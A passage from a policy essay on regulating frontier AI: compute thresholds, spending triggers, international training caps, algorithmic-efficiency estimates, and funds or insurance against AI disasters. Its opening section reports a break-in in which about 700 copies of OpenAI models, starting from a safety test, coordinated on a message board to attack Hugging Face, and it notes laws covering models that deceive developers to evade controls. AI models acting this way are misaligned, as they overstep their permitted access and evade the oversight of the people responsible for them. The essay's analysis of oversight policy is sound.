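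KQED gives a different and more convincing reason. SB 53 requires reports only of "critical safety incidents", which are mostly events in which someone is killed or injured or a catastrophic risk becomes real. The term also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but not in tests designed to provoke that behaviour. The break-in injured nobody and began in a safety test, so OpenAI would have had nothing to report however low California had set its compute threshold.

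McCandlish may also be right that some of the models involved were below 10²⁶. The break-in could therefore have failed both of the tests an incident must pass before a developer has to report it. If it did, fixing only one test would not have made it reportable.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed his earlier and stricter bill, SB 1047. That bill defined a safety incident more broadly, to include some cases in which a model acted on its own without causing injury. But it also applied only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost of more than $100 million, so it would have helped here only if OpenAI's models were large enough. In his veto message, Newsom objected that a focus on "the most expensive and large-scale models" could give the public false confidence, though SB 53, which he signed a year later, kept the same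 compute threshold.

The break-in also involved many copies of the models, a kind of scale that training compute can't measure. About 1,200 copies found a message board where they could communicate, and about 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local. Running 700 copies takes 700 times the computation of running one, but the training compute is the same.

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November the state published its own recommendations in *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. According to the summary in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the report recommends baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and expanded incident reporting.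 It would also allow the state to order a dangerous model shut down and to cap the use of AI to build more capable successors.

Wider incident reporting would address the gap that KQED identified, and standards for all companies would make the compute threshold matter less, but neither is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with the legislature on the recommendations from January.

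### Lowering the line to 10²⁵

Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do, and he considers that reasonable.

David Sacks, who used to advise the Trump administration on AI, objects that a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would apply rules meant for the most advanced systems to smaller firms with much weaker ones, which can less easily afford the cost (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). The article puts leading models at about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold. McCandlish's statement two days later suggests that figure is too high for most Claude models. Some frontier models are within a factor of ten of the threshold.

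Sacks's point about costs doesn't depend on that figure. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million. Duties that cost $1 million would add 7 per cent to the cost of the smaller run and 0.7 per cent to the cost of the larger one. A firm that spends $14 million on a training run may well be small, and an established developer that already employs a safety team would pay much less than $1 million to comply.

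The objection is strongest against a compute threshold used alone, as in the EU. Anthropic's proposal concerns large developers, and a revenue test like California's would exempt the firms Sacks has in mind. Some weaker models from large companies would then face extra paperwork, which is a much smaller problem.

A lower line would also go out of date. Suppose better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. A capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 3.3 × 10²⁵ after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two. Lowering the threshold tenfold would therefore restore its reach for about

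$$\frac{\ln 10}{\ln 3} \approx 2.1\ \text{years}.$$

If AI systems speed up research enough to raise the factor to ten, the adjustment lasts one year. SB 53 requires a state agency to review the law's definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature would still have to act on each review.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), propose a different trigger. They would apply frontier AI rules to companies that spend more than a certain amount each year on AI research or compute, whatever the size of any one model. The rules themselves would also deal mostly with how the company works. Ball and Ramakrishnan would keep some regulation of models and their uses, but in a smaller role. (Ball has since joined OpenAI.)

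This fits the Hugging Face case well, because the danger came from how OpenAI tested models, including an unreleased one, inside its own network. It would also help with efficient developers, which may keep every training run below 10²⁶ FLOP and still spend billions on experiments, failed runs and the computation their models use after training.

Four invented developers show how the triggers differ. The last column assumes a spending trigger of $1 billion a year.

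| Developer | Largest training run (FLOP) | Yearly revenue | Yearly AI research spending | EU threshold | California's heaviest duties | Spending trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large company that trains efficiently | 6 × 10²⁵ | $10 billion | $8 billion | Yes | No | Yes |
| Start-up with no product | 2 × 10²⁶ | 0 | $2 billion | Yes | No | Yes |
| Small firm that publishes its models | 2 × 10²⁵ | $50 million | $100 million | Yes | No | No |
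| Small firm that compresses another company's model | 10²⁴ | $50 million | $50 million | No | No | No |

California's heaviest duties don't apply to the first developer because it uses too little compute, or to the second, the start-up, because its revenue is too low, although the start-up would still have to report incidents. A spending trigger would cover both but not the third, a result Sacks would probably support.

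A spending trigger also has weaknesses. Accountants have more freedom in deciding what counts as AI research than engineers have in counting operations, and a company could divide its spending among subsidiaries unless the law adds them together, as California's revenue test does. A spending trigger also misses the fourth developer. If a firm can compress dangerous capabilities into a cheap model, no test based on money or compute will find it, and regulators would have to examine what the model can do. SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to developers that exceed both the compute threshold and the revenue test. A law that applied to developers meeting either the compute test or the spending test would miss fewer of them, because each trigger misses different developers.

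### The four checks applied to thresholds

A developer trying to stay out of SB 53's reach would train to just below 10²⁶ FLOP. McCandlish said that many Claude models used considerably less, so avoidance is an unlikely explanation for them. Simple arithmetic suggests that few developers would bother. Suppose the value of a model rises with the logarithm of its training compute, $b \ln T$, while the cost of training is $cT$. Without any law, the developer does best at $T^{\circ} = b/c$, where it spends $b$ on training. If that is above the threshold $T^{*}$, then stopping at the threshold loses it

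$$b\left[\ln\frac{T^{\circ}}{T^{*}} - 1 + \frac{T^{*}}{T^{\circ}}\right].$$

At the prices above, a developer that planned a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would lose $2.6 million by stopping at 10²⁶, and one that planned 3 × 10²⁶ would lose about $180 million. If duties above the threshold cost $5 million, the first developer would stop short to avoid them and the second would train as planned.

A compute threshold doesn't ration compute, so whether a developer can get more of it hardly matters. The greatest weakness of thresholds is that developers can substitute better algorithms and more inference compute for training compute. Developers do this to save money and improve their products, and would do so if no threshold existed. The law therefore misses capable models even when nobody is trying to evade it.

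There is almost no evidence yet on whether developers change their behaviour when a threshold changes. The best test would compare how thoroughly they examine models just above and just below a threshold. Aiyar and colleagues could study British banks because they had confidential figures for each bank's capital requirement. A similar study of AI would need the training compute for each model, which regulators could collect in confidence. The only signs so far are indirect. OpenAI published details of the break-in without a legal duty to do so and then asked for a stricter law, while Anthropic asked for a lower threshold. Companies seldom lobby for rules that cost them a lot, so the existing duties probably cost both companies little. Both may also expect the rules to cost their competitors more.

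A bank that can easily meet a reserve requirement is still subject to it. The bank complies by obtaining more reserves, and the supervisor can see that it has done so. When a compute threshold misses a model, the developer has no duties for that model, and the regulator may not know how capable it is. The closest equivalent in banking is the foreign branches in Britain that expanded their lending because British capital requirements didn't apply to them. Making reserves scarcer would tighten a reserve requirement, but making compute scarcer wouldn't bring in efficient models that already fall below the threshold. To cover those models, the regulator has to widen the law's scope, with a spending trigger or a power like the Commission's to designate models. It also has to make the duties strong enough to matter, or a company like OpenAI could be fully within the law's scope and still have nothing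 to report after a break-in.

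## Would a cap on training compute limit what AI systems can do?

A cap on training compute would slow AI progress but not stop it, because developers would keep finding ways to do more with the same computation. The size of the slowdown would depend mainly on how fast training methods improve, and published estimates of that rate vary widely.

### The proposed limits

*Taking control* (2023) recommended a global ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly the compute used to train ChatGPT at the time. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose the same limit in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, for a treaty led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt work on AI that would far surpass people at all cognitive tasks.

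*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four specify a level of compute, and the other four deal with how to check compliance. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and co-authors, and Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025) both propose the highest limit, 10²⁷ FLOP.

| Proposal | Largest training run allowed (FLOP) | Highest speed allowed (FLOP per second) | Monitoring or licensing starts at |
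|---|---|---|---|
| *Taking control* | 10²⁴ | No limit | An unspecified lower level |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | No limit | 10²² FLOP |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10²⁵ | No limit | No level given |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10¹⁷ per second |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ | 10²⁰ | 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10¹⁸ per second |

The third row follows Koopmanschap and Barten's classification. The paper itself mentions 10²⁵ only as an example of a ceiling.

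A training run at MIRI's proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about a million dollars, according to MIRI, and DeepSeek's R1 model used about four times as much compute. MIRI set the limit this low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would need. It also expects a treaty to take a year or two to come into force, by which time the same compute would produce a better model.

A cap of 10²⁷ floating-point operations (FLOP) would bind few developers at first. McCandlish disclosed that most of this year's Claude models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Training compute at the frontier has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026. At that rate, a developer now at 10²⁶ FLOP would reach the cap in about 17 months.

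The speed limits are much tighter. Nvidia's H100 chip, the usual unit for comparing AI hardware, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a limit of 10¹⁹ corresponds to about 10,000 H100s. The largest known data centre has the capacity of 1.5 million. At 10¹⁹ operations a second, a training run would take more than three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, so under *A Narrow Path* most developers would reach the speed limit long before the cap.

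### Better methods

Suppose that better methods multiply the efficiency of training by $g$ each year. After $t$ years, a run at a fixed cap $C$ matches what would take

$$C \times g^{t}$$

with today's methods. If efficiency triples each year, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP matches 9 × 10²⁵ of today's training after two years.

The factor of three comes from Ho and colleagues (2024). Most newer estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models across many tests and finds that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of tenfold when all stages of training are included. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) combines four earlier estimates into a lower figure of 2.5. The highest of these estimates is in MIRI's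 *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which looks at how little compute later models need to match an earlier one.

| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Today's equivalent of a 10²⁵ FLOP run after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 2.5 (range 1.5 to 7.5) | 6.3 × 10²⁵ (2.3 × 10²⁵ to 5.6 × 10²⁶) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 9 × 10²⁵ |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 | 3.6 × 10²⁶ |
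| Epoch AI | 10 (range 2 to 50) | 10²⁷ (4 × 10²⁵ to 2.5 × 10²⁸) |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 | 3.6 × 10²⁸ |

These estimates don't all measure the same thing. Tadepalli gives half the weight to the falling cost of running models, so 2.5 partly reflects that cost. Epoch AI's figure is closest to what a regulator would need for a cap on all training, but Anson Ho, who wrote the piece, calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Developers are secretive about training compute, and few tests stay useful long enough to compare old models with new ones. MIRI's rate is probably too high for progress at the frontier, where nobody has a stronger model to learn from. It is more relevant to a cap like 10²⁴, which would put developers well behind models that already exist. A regulator would do better to plan for a range of 2 to 50 than to rely on any single number.

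All these rates come from years in which training compute was growing, and a cap might lower them. Some methods help large training runs much more than small ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a method that doubles efficiency at 10¹⁵ FLOP and multiplies it by 1,000 at 10²⁵. With such methods, measured efficiency rises as developers train larger models, even without new inventions.

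Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for such methods by training small models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Most innovations improved efficiency less than twofold, whatever the size of the model. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was the exception, because its advantage over the older LSTM design grew with compute. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, they could account for a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold. The Transformer contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and training data, which also matters more in large runs, contributed a factor of 3.7. Everything else contributed a factor of about 2.6, which Tadepalli converts into a gain of roughly 9 per cent a year.

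If only 9 per cent remained under a cap, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP two years later would match a run of just 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start, and the cap would be very effective. That seems too optimistic, because the experiments used less than 10¹⁸ FLOP and the results for 2023 therefore rest on a long extrapolation. They also mostly leave out better training data and later stages of training. Epoch AI also points out that models improved over the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute.

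Even with fast efficiency gains, a cap would cause a real delay. Without one, training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency by a factor of $g$, so the two together grow by $5g$. With a cap at today's frontier, only efficiency grows. Progress that would have taken $t$ years then takes

$$t \times \frac{\ln 5 + \ln g}{\ln g}.$$

Under a cap, two years of progress would take 4.9 years if efficiency triples each year, 3.4 years if it rises tenfold, and almost 40 years if it rises by 9 per cent. These figures apply only if the cap doesn't change the rate of efficiency growth, but developers who can't train larger models might well put more effort into efficiency.

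### More computation after the first training run

Developers can also spend their compute at a different stage. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Post-training is the training that follows the long first run. On some tests, the reasoning models from this kind of work improved efficiency as much as the Transformer had.

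A cap that counts every stage of training already covers post-training for new models. Existing models are harder to deal with because a treaty would probably leave them in use, and some took far more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues therefore set a separate limit on post-training, which Koopmanschap and Barten list as 10²³ FLOP.

A developer can also substitute computation during use for training compute, but it pays for that computation again with every answer. Tadepalli cites a 2023 estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson that ten to a hundred times more training compute can cut the cost of running a model by about a factor of ten. Conversely, a developer limited to a tenth of the training compute might need three to ten times as much computation per answer to compensate.

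At the earlier prices, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs $140 million and one of 10²⁵ costs $14 million. Suppose the larger model can answer a question for 1 cent, and the smaller one needs 10 cents to do equally well. A cap of 10²⁵ then saves the developer $126 million in training but adds 9 cents to the cost of each answer, which cancels the saving after 1.4 billion answers. A popular chatbot passes that number quickly, and the cap makes it much more expensive to run. But a customer with one very valuable task can get an equally good answer by paying 10 cents instead of 1.

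This is a problem for a regulator worried about a few extremely harmful uses, because the cap mostly makes ordinary uses more expensive. Running a model for longer also can't always make up for less training, since a model that lacks necessary knowledge may fail at a task however long it runs. Villalobos and Atkinson's estimate predates reasoning models.

### Lowering the cap or counting more under it

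A regulator could lower the cap as training methods improve. If efficiency rises tenfold each year, a cap of 10²⁵ operations has to fall to 10²³ after two years to keep the same effect. If the regulator only divides the cap by three each year, the largest legal training run still becomes about 3.3 times as effective every year.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests that, instead of guessing how fast training efficiency improves, regulators could run a broad set of capability tests and lower the limit whenever a model reaches a given score with less compute than before. This should work reasonably well for gradual improvement, but a sudden jump is harder to handle because the regulator learns about it only after somebody has trained a model that benefits from it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2,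 equal to about two years of progress at the usual rate.

A lower cap is also harder to enforce because fewer chips are needed to exceed it. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, as in the earlier cost example, 10,000 H100s need about a month to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, and 100 H100s can reach 10²³ FLOP in the same time. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could find most facilities with 10,000 chips if nobody tried to hide them, but that detection gets much harder below that size. Scher and colleagues would require any cluster of more than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility, but MIRI concedes that clusters this small probably can't be monitored reliably.

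Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better training methods, arguing that if a treaty limits only compute, capabilities will continue to rise through better algorithms. They think the restrictions are enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, though they admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. The research restrictions address the efficiency problem more directly than any other part of their plan, and are probably the hardest part to get governments to accept.

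Regulators could instead count more kinds of computation. *Keep the Future Human* counts all the computation that contributed to a model's output, including data preparation, training and producing the answer. If another AI model generated some of the training data, that model's computation counts too. A developer can't get under a limit on this total by moving work from training to use, because both count toward it.

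A total of 10²⁷ FLOP, however, leaves a lot of room for computation after training. A model that uses 500 billion parameters per token needs about 10¹² operations to produce each token. If training took 9 × 10²⁶ operations, the remaining 10²⁶ would be enough for the model to produce 100 trillion tokens while working on a single answer.

The proposed speed limits are loose by the same measure. If the 700 or so copies of OpenAI's models that attacked Hugging Face had each been this size and produced 50 tokens a second, together they would have needed 3.5 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. *A Narrow Path* would not require even a licence at that speed.

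### Chips and power are not like reserves

A central bank creates reserves when banks run short, but no equivalent body supplies extra compute when AI developers run short. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the price of an hour on an AI chip had risen about 30 per cent by May, most likely because Anthropic and OpenAI were buying so much compute.

Adding computing capacity takes time. A data centre that draws a gigawatt of power takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the memory they need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Even so, the total capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, though this is only half as fast as the growth in compute used for the largest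 training runs.

A single developer can get more compute straight away if it pays enough. Anthropic agreed to rent a data centre with the capacity of about 300,000 H100s, and part of another, from its competitor xAI for up to $15 billion a year. This resembles one bank lending reserves to another in a system without a central bank, because the deal moved chips to the company that valued them more without increasing the world's supply.

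The world's supply of AI computing power doesn't yet tightly limit the largest developers. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, of which perhaps 16 million were in operation. OpenAI used about 1.7 million and Anthropic probably more than a million. Together with xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta, they probably used less than half of the total. The rest served smaller developers, scientific models and social media recommendation systems, among other things.

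For a few years, the leading companies can increase their compute faster than the world's supply grows by taking chips from other users. In Epoch AI's illustration, Anthropic and OpenAI together start with 20 per cent of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year while the total triples. Within five years they would hold about 80 per cent, and after that they could grow only as fast as the supply. For their compute to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its investment every year, from a level already approaching a trillion dollars.

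### Limiting one run or limiting the total

If OpenAI's 1.7 million H100s ran all year at 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, they would perform about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would use about 1/2,000 of that, and a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would use about 1/20. Capping individual runs at either size would leave the company free to use nearly all its compute for other runs, experiments and serving customers.

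A cap could even help the search for better methods. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, saying that many ideas work well in small tests but fail in large ones. Under a cap of 10²⁵, a company with this much compute could in principle test 2,000 ideas a year at the largest size the law allowed.

Under a limit on total compute, a developer that wants to run its models for longer has to give up some training or some experiments. Such a limit would also bind as soon as it fell below what companies would otherwise buy, and the high prices they already pay for compute suggest that they would lose a lot. It would have to be international. *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, by ControlAI, which campaigns for a global ban on superintelligence, argues that banning new data centres in one country would not stop companies from pursuing superintelligence.

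Governments could limit total compute by restricting chip production, which two of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison would do. Chips that count their own operations would allow finer control, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates them as still needing research and development.

Even if total compute were fixed, better methods would let AI systems do more with it. *The Price of Progress* (2025) argues that if compute can't keep growing, AI labour can grow only as fast as models become more efficient to run. Tadepalli cites an estimate that this efficiency rises 3.2-fold a year on a test of graduate-level science. At that rate, the same chips could do about ten times as much of this work after two years.

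In Pollin's account, banks short of reserves keep lending by managing with fewer. AI developers short of chips would likewise manage with fewer, and they appear to be very good at it.

How far they could get depends on how much research itself needs compute. Let $H$ be the work of researchers, human or AI, and $E$ the compute available for experiments. A standard way to combine them is

$$R = \left[\tfrac{1}{2}H^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac{1}{2}E^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}},$$

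where $R$ is research output and $\sigma$ measures how easily one input replaces the other. Suppose $H$ and $E$ start out equal, and then AI provides ten times as much research work while compute for experiments stays fixed. If $\sigma$ is close to zero, output hardly rises. At 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses for substitution between research tasks, it rises 2.1-fold, and at 2 it rises 4.3-fold. Tadepalli reports that published estimates for compute and research labour run all the way from no substitution to easy substitution, so the evidence doesn't settle how tightly a fixed total would hold research back.

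Tadepalli also asks whether AI research could speed itself up without new chips or human researchers. This requires AI to take over research tasks and become more efficient, both quickly enough. The second condition is less clearly met. Efficiency has grown at a continuous rate of 0.92 a year and research staff at 0.86, a ratio of 1.07, which means that each doubling of research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. When the ratio is above 1, each round of research improves efficiency by more than enough to support the next. The plausible range for the ratio is 0.45 to 2.52, and both conditions hold in 49 per cent of the simulations.

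Tadepalli warns against treating 49 per cent as the probability of such an acceleration. The model includes the compute that runs AI researchers but not the compute they would need for experiments and for training new models. A limit on total compute would make both scarce, so it would probably restrain AI research more than the simulations suggest.

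## Requiring AI developers to hold money against possible harm

In 2026, Peter Chatwell, a former investment-bank trader who now works on explainable AI, proposed requiring each leading developer to hold a fund that grows with the risk its models create, much as a bank's required capital grows with its risk-weighted assets. One attraction of a rule about money is that better training methods, which gradually weaken a limit on compute, don't reduce the cost of a disaster.

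Chatwell bases the fund on what customers pay to use a model, and offers the percentages below only as an illustration. The last column applies them to revenue of $32.6 billion a year. That is twice the revenue for the first half of 2026 that EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports for Anthropic.

| Type of model | What outsiders can verify | Fund as a share of revenue | Fund at Anthropic's revenue |
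|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow and specialised | Mathematical proofs cover more than 80% of outputs | 1–3% | $0.3–1.0 billion |
| General and audited | It passes standard tests and outside attempts to make it misbehave | 5–10% | $1.6–3.3 billion |
| Highly capable and opaque | Very little | 20–35% or more | $6.5–11.4 billion |

Chatwell compares today's AI developers to trading desks before the 2008 financial crisis, when risk managers had too little power over traders. The researchers who check a developer's models work for that developer and receive some of their pay in its shares. If a developer had to hold more money against possible harm from an opaque model, investors would expect lower returns from that model, so the developer would have a financial reason to make its models easier to verify.

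### A fund is not the same as capital

Chatwell describes banks as placing capital at the central bank in case their bets go wrong, which confuses capital with reserves.

The confusion matters because many AI developers would easily pass an ordinary capital test. Suppose a company raises 80 from shareholders, borrows nothing and spends all of it on chips. Its capital equals 100 per cent of its assets, but it has no cash for victims. The chips may sell for much less after a disaster, and a company that had spent the money on researchers might have almost nothing to sell. A rule meant to ensure that victims are paid would have to make developers hold safe, easily sold assets, such as government bonds, that other creditors could not claim.

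One commenter objected that banks face capital rules because they pose direct financial risks, whereas people who worry about AI mostly fear extinction and the loss of livelihoods. AI developers also don't lend money to the economy. Chatwell agreed that the non-financial harms matter more, but replied that money is tangible and is probably the only means of pressure policymakers have. That goes too far, since European and Californian law already impose duties unrelated to a developer's finances.

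Chatwell's reply about fines is better. Governments often fine utilities that cause harm, but a company has little reason to save for a fine it may never have to pay, because idle money lowers its return on equity. As an alternative, he suggested making the businesses that use AI bear the cost of misaligned models, so that they would look for safer ones.

The commenter is right that banks and AI developers differ, but the difference partly supports Chatwell's argument. A depositor chooses a bank and can leave it, whereas someone who loses electricity in an AI-driven cyberattack never chose the developer and had no chance to ask whether it could pay for the damage.

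### When a company can't pay for the worst harm

Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it doesn't have enough assets to compensate its victims fully. Such a company also has too little reason to prevent the harm. Trout (2025) notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that this affects individuals and, in very large disasters, large companies too.

Suppose a precaution costs a developer $c$ a year and lowers the yearly chance of a disaster by $\Delta p$. The disaster would do harm $H$, and the developer's owners can lose at most $A$. If courts would hold the developer liable, and the owners care only about money, they pay for the precaution when

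$$\Delta p \times \min(H, A) \ge c.$$

Suppose a disaster would cost $100 billion, and a $200 million precaution would lower its yearly chance from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The precaution is worth $500 million a year to the public. The owners have $5 billion to lose apart from the fund.

| Size of the fund | Most the owners can lose in this disaster | Yearly value of the precaution to them | Do they pay for it? |
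|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5 billion | $25 million | No |
| $20 billion | $25 billion | $125 million | No |
| $35 billion | $40 billion | $200 million | They break even |
| $95 billion | $100 billion | $500 million | Yes |
| $150 billion | $100 billion | $500 million | Yes |

A fund of $20 billion isn't enough to make the owners take this precaution, though they would take any that cost less than $125 million. Raising the fund above $95 billion wouldn't increase their incentive, because they would already stand to lose the full cost of the disaster.

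The fund also adds nothing to this incentive unless it increases what the owners can lose. A company with $50 billion in bonds that moves $20 billion of them into a trust still has $50 billion at stake. The trust does protect victims better, because the company can no longer spend the $20 billion.

A valuable company's owners can also lose far more than its cash. Investors valued Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading in November 2026, and they would lose all of that if a disaster destroyed the company. So the company may have a strong reason to prevent a $100 billion disaster and still be unable to pay for one, because its shares could collapse just when it needed to sell them. The very worst disasters could also cost more than the owners have to lose. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic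 cost the United States $16 trillion, about nine times Anthropic's valuation.

A fund that varies with risk gives the developer another reason to take care. Suppose shareholders expect a return of 12 per cent and government bonds pay 4 per cent. Each $1 billion in the fund then costs the developer $80 million a year. If the precaution lowers the required fund from $20 billion to $17 billion, the developer saves $240 million a year, which is more than the precaution costs. The developer saves that money whether or not a disaster happens, and however large one would be, provided the regulator can measure the reduction in risk.

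Like a developer's fund, bank capital pays for losses and makes growth and risk more expensive. A developer's fund can pay only for harm up to its own size, but the extra cost can influence the developer even when the possible harm is far larger.

### Who else could pay

Developers already struggle to buy much insurance. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 think-tank paper, reports that OpenAI has roughly $300 million of cover and that Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds. Specialist AI policies cover at most $25–50 million per customer. More than 60 insurers have asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies.

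**Compulsory insurance.** A government could require developers to buy cover, but insurers might not sell enough of it. After talking to insurers, Trout expects a few of them to offer up to a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, charging 6–10 per cent of the maximum payout each year, but probably to refuse much more than $500 million. Trout therefore wants developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they didn't, the government could force insurers to provide the cover jointly.

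**Catastrophe bonds.** Reti and Weil propose these in AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026). Investors put money into a separate legal entity, which holds it in safe assets. The developer pays them every year, and they lose some or all of their money if a defined disaster happens. Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2 per cent a year and add four to six times that amount to attract investors, so the developer pays

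$$2\% + (4\text{ to }6) \times 2\% = 10\text{–}14\%$$

of the sum covered. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds would cover about $350–500 million. Reti and Weil think the market could reach $3–5 billion within years.

At these prices, bonds cost a developer about as much as holding its own fund, which costs 8 per cent a year on the figures above plus the same expected loss of 2 per cent. But with bonds, investors rather than the developer lose their money in a disaster, so Reti and Weil would charge each developer according to an independent safety index.

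It is also hard to define when the bonds should pay. Waiting for a court judgment is accurate but slow. Using a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, allows quick payment, but the event may not match the actual harm. Investors may also dislike bonds that lose value when their technology shares do.

**Joint liability.** Friedman would make the other leading developers pay whatever the responsible one can't. Suppose a company that can pay $40 billion causes the $100 billion disaster, and its competitors owe the other $60 billion. The same precaution is then worth $200 million a year to that company and $300 million to its competitors, for a total equal to the full public benefit of $500 million. The competitors would gain from paying part of the precaution's cost, if they knew about the danger and could reach an agreement.

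Friedman would set each company's share by how risky it is, estimated from figures such as compute, parameters and revenue. A formula based on compute would undercharge efficient developers, for the same reason that compute thresholds miss them. Companies might also take less care if competitors paid for their mistakes. Friedman's cleanest solution is to charge the other companies only after the responsible one has run out of money. However, bankruptcy could disrupt that company's safety work or pass its staff and technology to a less careful owner.

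*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) presents the three layers of cover for American nuclear power as a possible model for AI. Ordinary insurers cover about the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. Under the same limits, the public would pay about $86.5 billion for a $100 billion AI disaster.

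| Arrangement | Who bears the loss | When they provide the money | Rough amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own fund | The developer | Before any harm | $6.5–11.4 billion at Chatwell's top rate and Anthropic's revenue |
| Compulsory insurance | Insurers or a mutual | After a valid claim, from capital raised beforehand | $2 billion or more in Trout's preferred design |
| Catastrophe bonds | Investors | Before any harm | $350–500 million at first |
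| Joint liability | Other developers | After the responsible company runs out of money | Whatever the others can pay |
| Nuclear model | Insurers, the industry, then the government | Mostly after the harm | $13.5 billion before the government pays |

Trout and colleagues treat losses above $50 billion as nearly uninsurable on private markets, so private arrangements are unlikely to cover the worst cases. A government guarantee can cover those losses, but it encourages growth, whereas a capital rule makes growth more expensive. Trout and colleagues see encouraging growth as an advantage, since the nuclear guarantee gave insurers and electricity companies the confidence to invest. A regulator who wanted to slow developers down would have to charge them a realistic price for the guarantee.

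### Would a $20 billion requirement bind?

Trout estimates that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of commercial insurance, and asks which developers could pay that much in damages. On 2025 figures, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, but most start-ups couldn't. Anthropic, then worth about $60 billion, was a doubtful case.

Anthropic's financial position has since changed greatly. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* that Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 came to about $81 billion. The company may have received less, because existing shareholders had also planned to sell. A $20 billion requirement would equal about a quarter of the offering. At the first day's closing price, Anthropic could raise another $20 billion by issuing new shares worth little more than 1 per cent of the company.

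At 8 per cent, the fund would cost $1.6 billion a year, about a tenth of the $15 billion a year that Anthropic agreed to pay xAI for computing capacity. The true cost would probably be lower, since shareholders may accept a smaller return from a company that owns so many safe bonds. The rule would bind in that Anthropic would otherwise use the money differently. But it probably wouldn't make Anthropic train a smaller model, especially since a fixed sum costs the same whatever the company does.

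Chatwell's percentages do create a cost that rises with sales. At 20 per cent of revenue, each additional dollar of yearly revenue requires another 20 cents in the fund, which costs the developer

$$0.20 \times (12\% - 4\%) = 1.6\%$$

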